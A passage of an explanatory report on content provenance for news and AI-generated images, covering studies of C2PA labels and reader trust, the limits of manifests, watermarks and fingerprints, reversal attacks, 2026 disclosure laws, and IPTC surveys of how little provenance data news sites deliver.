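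The panels often helped people doubt deceptive media, especially composites assembled from two or more sources. For deceptive media that were not composites, some ratings rose and others fell. That group probably includes real pictures with false captions, the problem the NPP had set out to solve. Showing a date and a place in a panel may therefore not be enough if readers have to notice for themselves that these contradict the caption.

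Provenance also did some harm when the panel showed the record as incomplete or invalid. People then trusted the content less, and in some cases stopped believing honest media. Feng and colleagues conclude that users confuse the credibility of the record with that of the picture. This is a serious problem for news, because ordinary processing can break a manifest without anyone intending to deceive. NPP participants had described the reverse effect, saying they would lose trust in a label that appeared on wrong information.

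### Which details help

NPP participants found a simple badge unconvincing. The best test of that finding is an experiment by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, reported in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*. In late 2024, they showed news previews to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Each person saw three previews from an outlet with high public trust, such as the BBC, and three from one with low trust, such as The Sun. The pictures had either no label or one of three increasingly detailed labels underneath. The table shows how many points each label added on seven-point scales, compared with no label.

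| Label | Clarity about the image's origin and content | Credibility of the images | Trust in the outlet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logo only | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Source, date, place and a note on edits | 1.51 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Full details, including how the outlet verified the image | 2.01 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The logo alone barely increased trust, and in the United States it did not increase it at all. The fullest label raised trust by half a point, from about 3.9, which supports the NPP's advice to give readers details. But the experiment used only genuine stock and editorial pictures, mostly with business stories, and the researchers invented details to fill some gaps in the labels. It therefore could not test whether detailed labels lead people to trust the right things.

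The BBC's research also matches much of what the NPP found. Bevan and colleagues surveyed 200 people and interviewed 15. Participants wanted a description, the time, date and place, the name of the publisher, and whether anyone had edited the picture or used AI. About three-quarters preferred a medium amount of information. They also wanted to know whether somebody had verified the image, ideally an independent body, whereas NPP participants had preferred "sourced" to "verified". The difference may be smaller than it looks, since both groups wanted to see what the label was based on. Feng and colleagues found that changing their label's wording or design had no significant effect.

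The NPP team had also removed the word "blockchain" from its interface. *Usable News Authentication* (Francis, Barwulor and colleagues, 2024) compared a display modelled on a cryptocurrency log with a more visual one, using 160 participants. People found the visual version harder to adopt, but it led them to trust the news more, especially when it appeared on the article page. The study had only about 40 people per version, so it gives modest support for hiding the technology from readers.

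### Which readers gain trust

The NPP team expected provenance to help most where trust was already high, but later research gives little support to this. *Transparency, Trust, and Security Needs* (Francis, Monroe and colleagues, 2023), co-authored by former NPP fellow Bernat Ivancsics, surveyed a representative sample of 400 American digital news consumers and interviewed 19 of them. Many participants judged news by its politics, but people of all political orientations saw value in independent provenance tools. They said that a permanent log of an article's original date, content and publisher, and of later changes, would make news more trustworthy. They had not yet used such a tool, but their answers suggest that it could also reach the NPP's "distrustful news skeptics".

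The BBC found that provenance had a mostly neutral effect on trust. It significantly increased trust among people who didn't use the BBC but made no difference to regular users, who already trusted it, according to Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance*. Trattner and colleagues also cite a much more favorable BBC figure, that labels increased trust among 83 percent of participants. That figure may come from the live trial, in which the BBC collected feedback from readers who had used the panel and were therefore probably more interested than most.

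Trattner and colleagues report that labels had a stronger effect on people who already used an outlet, which they contrast with the BBC's results. But the BBC measured trust, while the Norwegian comparison of users and non-users measured how clear and credible the images seemed. The fullest label raised trust in low-trust outlets by about 0.16 points more than in high-trust ones, which fits the BBC's explanation that trusted outlets have less to gain. Readers' general trust in the media, age and politics made no significant difference to the effect. The fullest label raised image credibility by only about 0.12 points more among existing users than among non-users, so the disagreement matters much less than how much detail a publisher shows.

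## AI-generated media and the state of provenance, 2024–2026

Four of the largest AI developers joined the C2PA's steering committee in 2024: Google in February, OpenAI in May, and Meta and Amazon in September. TikTok followed in July 2026, according to C2PA (2026). The standard had grown partly out of attempts to protect news photos and broadcasts, but it needed little adaptation to label AI output. A manifest already records whether a program created a file or opened an existing one, so an image generator only has to add that AI created it. The term for this, "Digital Source Type," comes from the news industry, where it is a field in IPTC's photo metadata standard. IPTC's survey software also looks for the field in C2PA manifests, according to *About Metawatch* (2026).

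News publishers sign their reports to protect their reputation, so they want the signature to last. But anyone who plans to pass off an AI-generated image as a photograph has a reason to remove its label, and can do so easily.

### What a screenshot removes

Suppose a man asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded street, so that he can post it as news:

1. The generator makes the picture. The company's server writes a manifest that names AI as the source, adds a hash of the picture and signs it.
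2. The man downloads the file. If he ran it through a validator now, he would correctly learn that AI made the picture.
3. He opens the picture on his phone and takes a screenshot. The phone saves the pixels on the screen as a new file, without the manifest.
4. He posts the screenshot with a caption about a river that burst its banks an hour ago. Anyone who checks it finds no credentials.

When a check finds no provenance data, viewers can't conclude whether a picture is real or AI-generated. A real photo of a flood would usually give the same result, because most cameras don't sign pictures and some social media sites remove metadata during upload. Some AI pictures never had a label in the first place. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026) points out that malicious content from open-source models will not carry these marks. Twelve people at Microsoft wrote the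 paper, including Horvitz, England and Malvar, who had worked on the technology behind Project Origin.

A valid credential doesn't show that a post is true either, because the signature covers the picture and the assertions in the manifest but not the text someone types above it. If the man had instead posted a signed photo of a burst water main and blamed the river, the validator would have confirmed the camera and the hash, but the caption would still have been false. Young and colleagues write that validation shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, and that readers must then decide how far they believe the signer.

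### Watermarks and fingerprints

An invisible watermark is one of two ways companies can recover a provenance manifest that has been separated from its file. When the generator makes a picture, an encoder changes the pixels very slightly to embed an identification number. A decoder can later read the number, which leads to a copy of the manifest in the company's database. Because the watermark is part of the picture, it can survive changes that destroy the metadata, possibly including a screenshot.

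Watermark detection is probabilistic, so a decoder will sometimes miss a watermark or find one that isn't there. Attackers can copy a watermark from one picture into another, though this is difficult. They can also remove it, and Young and colleagues cite research in which removal was nearly perfect and did little damage to the image or sound. Publishing the decoder increases the risk, because an attacker can feed it altered copies and learn from the results how the watermark works. Young and colleagues call this an "oracle attack" and suggest using several watermarks or separate keys before opening a detector to the public.

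The other way is a fingerprint, meaning a perceptual hash like the one in the Times' Chrome extension. The company stores the fingerprint and later searches for similar ones, without anyone having to add anything to the picture. This works well after ordinary handling such as a change of file format. But two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, and an attacker can make invisible changes that prevent a match or cause a false one. Someone therefore has to check the possible matches, and storing enough material for that is expensive. Young and colleagues recommend fingerprints for manual investigation but rule them out as a basis for confident public answers.

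### High-confidence authentication

The most useful part of the Microsoft study is its analysis of the three methods together. Young and colleagues assume that a company generates and signs a picture on its own secure servers, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint. They then list 60 combinations of results that a checker could get after various attacks and errors. "High confidence" means that the file is the same as the one the company signed and that nobody has changed the company's statements about it. Sorting the 60 combinations by what the answer depends on gives this table:

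| What the checker finds | Confidence | Combinations |
|---|---|---:|
| A valid manifest in the file, with a matching hash | High | 16 |
| No valid manifest in the file, but a watermark that leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash | High | 4 |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest, but the hash does not match | Low | 10 |
| A fingerprint match, with no usable manifest or watermark | Lowest | 18 |
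| No usable manifest, watermark or fingerprint | None | 12 |

The counts don't show how often each case occurs. Young and colleagues expect most files to get no answer until many more companies use C2PA.

Both high-confidence cases require a matching cryptographic hash. A watermark can therefore restore a picture's provenance with high confidence if somebody deleted only the manifest from the file, but it can't do so for the flood picture. The watermark may survive the screenshot and lead to the right manifest, but the screenshot is a new file with a different hash, so the result is low confidence.

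Young and colleagues suggest that makers of public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, or at least separate them clearly from the rest, to prevent confusion and keep people from trusting weak results too much. This seems too cautious for AI labels. A surviving watermark is fairly good evidence that a picture passed through an AI tool, and a checker that hides it would leave the man's followers without that evidence. The case for caution is stronger when somebody uses the tools to discredit a real photo.

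### Turning the labels around

Young and colleagues call such tricks "reversal" attacks. Somebody opens a genuine photo in an AI editor and erases an unimportant detail. The editor truthfully signs and watermarks the result as edited with AI. A checker that reads only the watermark may then report the whole picture as AI-generated, and the person in it can dismiss it as a fake. To prevent this, Young and colleagues want checkers to show a thumbnail of the original and mark the area that changed, so people can judge whether the edit matters.

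An attacker can also pass off an AI picture as a camera photo by stripping its manifest and watermark, then signing it with a certificate stolen from somebody's device. The signature will pass verification until someone reports the theft and the certificate is removed from the trust list.

Another attack falsifies dates, which were the NPP's main concern. Ordinary photo metadata is unsigned, so anyone can change the date on a photo of an old disaster and present it as current. Young and colleagues propose ignoring unsigned metadata, which keeps the false date off the screen. But readers then see no date at all, and in the Times' fire demonstration the true date exposed the misleading post.

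Platforms also differ in what they show. Young and colleagues made a picture with Microsoft Designer, an AI image tool, and applied Content Credentials on February 17, 2026. LinkedIn displayed the credentials icon automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the user posting the picture chose to add one. C2PA's figure of more than 3 billion items that TikTok has labeled as AI-generated should therefore be read with care, because it combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' own labels without a breakdown.

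When every mark is missing, the only automatic option is software that looks for traces of AI in the picture itself. Project Origin's partners had argued in 2020 that detection would fail as fakes improved. At Microsoft, Young and colleagues later estimated that the company's own detectors could be about 95 percent accurate on known generators if nobody is trying to fool them. Ready-made detectors do much worse, and in published tests deliberate attacks pushed the share of deepfakes detected below 70 percent, sometimes below 30. The better a detector is, the more people will believe it when it misses a fake. Young and colleagues would keep detection as a last resort, and as the main defense against open-source models.

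### Phones, cameras and computers

The 60 combinations apply to pictures that a company makes and signs online. A camera or computer that signs offline is harder to trust, because its owner controls it. On an ordinary PC, an administrator can alter any program, including the one that writes the manifest, and so get a valid signature on a false statement. Phones are easier to secure because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has bypassed the system's protections and can confirm that the signing program is running unmodified.

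Samsung's Galaxy S25, released in February 2025, was the first line of phones with built-in C2PA support, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members* (2025), but Samsung used it for content that people create or edit with generative AI. Google's Pixel 10 signs photos when the camera takes them, which is roughly what Koppel needed a test phone to do in 2021. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports that the Pixel 10 was also the first device to reach the higher of the two security levels in C2PA's Conformance Program, which tests products against the standard.

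Version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA announced on February 9, 2026, lets a certificate reflect how secure the signing device is. Young and colleagues note that nobody has settled how to show this to readers. The version also covers live video and plain text, and it gives users more specific details of changes such as resizing and redaction, which are both routine in news.

### Disclosure rules in December 2026

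In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The requirement has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply, so the requirement now applies to both.

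Since August the Act has also required clear labels on deepfakes and certain AI-generated text about matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduces a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), the code generally calls for providers to use several layers of marking, and fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

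The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, which also took effect on August 2, covers publicly accessible generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The Washington State Legislature has passed a similar law, *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), which takes effect on February 1, 2027.

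California's law requires disclosures to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. A manifest alone would hardly qualify, because a screenshot does not preserve it, so providers have a strong reason to add watermarks. But if the public detection tool reads watermarks, it gives attackers the access that Young and colleagues warn about.

For news photos, the more important California rules begin on January 1, 2027. Large online platforms will have to detect provenance data, keep it where technically feasible and let users inspect it. Koren had wanted much the same for the NPP. Young and colleagues worry that the rules' wording could also cover unsigned IPTC metadata, which anyone can forge. Platforms can show provenance data only if publishers leave it in their pictures, and these rules do not require newspapers to sign ordinary photographs.

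### What news sites publish

IPTC measures how much of this data reaches readers. Every month, its software checks the main picture in up to 20 recent articles from each news site it visits. On November 1, 2026, it analyzed 7,350 images from 477 sites, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026). Only 9.9 percent had any IPTC metadata, and 0.54 percent, or about 40 images, had a C2PA manifest. The software found no metadata at 377 of the sites.

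IPTC's *NY Times* (2026) lists 14 Times images from the November survey, none with IPTC metadata or a C2PA manifest. The images listed for the two other news organizations in Project Origin also had neither, even though one of them, the BBC, helps run the C2PA. IPTC's *CBC News* (2026) lists 19 images from the same survey, and IPTC's *BBC News* (2026) lists 20 from October 1.

These samples are small. If one in ten of the Times' main photos had credentials, a random sample of 14 would still include none of those photos nearly a quarter of the time. The result is good evidence that the Times does not routinely deliver signed photos to its readers, but it doesn't rule out occasional use. The survey also doesn't show whether a publisher left the metadata out or lost it during delivery. All 14 Times images came through Fastly, a content delivery network, and some of these networks strip metadata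 when they resize pictures. The Times' newsroom may well keep full records in its own archive, which IPTC's software can't access. The survey covers only photos, so it excludes work such as France Télévisions' signed news bulletins.

An older survey suggests that the Times' result is long-standing. In 2019, the year the NPP began, the image-tracking company IMATAG checked between 1,000 and 7,000 pictures on each of several news sites and found credit metadata on 0 percent of the Times' images, the same share IPTC found in 2026. The newspaper was therefore publishing photos without embedded credits while its researchers studied how to show readers where photos came from.

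The few C2PA manifests on news sites mostly don't come from photographers. According to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026), 15 of the 6,845 images in the July 1 survey had a manifest. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four (all on its own website), Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker or news publisher had signed any. Fifteen images are too few for firm conclusions, but on these sites C2PA was used more often to label AI pictures than to vouch for news photos.

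The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, written around the New Year, is much more optimistic. It reports that the CAI has grown to more than 6,000 members, that the Pixel 10 has brought provenance to millions of people, and that Sony's PXW-Z300 brings it to professional video. These claims are compatible with IPTC's figures, because the CAI counts members and products, while IPTC counts pictures that readers receive. For example, a photographer at a member newspaper can own a camera that signs pictures, but the newspaper's website may discard the signature.

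C2PA goes further in its February announcement, writing that more than 6,000 members and affiliates "have live applications" of Content Credentials. This is probably a loose restatement of the membership figure, since joining an organization that promotes a standard is much easier than rebuilding a publishing system to use it.

Publishers can keep metadata on their images when they try. IMATAG found credit metadata on none of *USA Today*'s images in 2019, but IPTC found it on 74 to 95 percent of the newspaper's images in four surveys during 2026. That metadata is unsigned, but it shows that a large newspaper can deliver a photo's details to readers through its website. In the same four surveys, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, and eighteen went from some to none.
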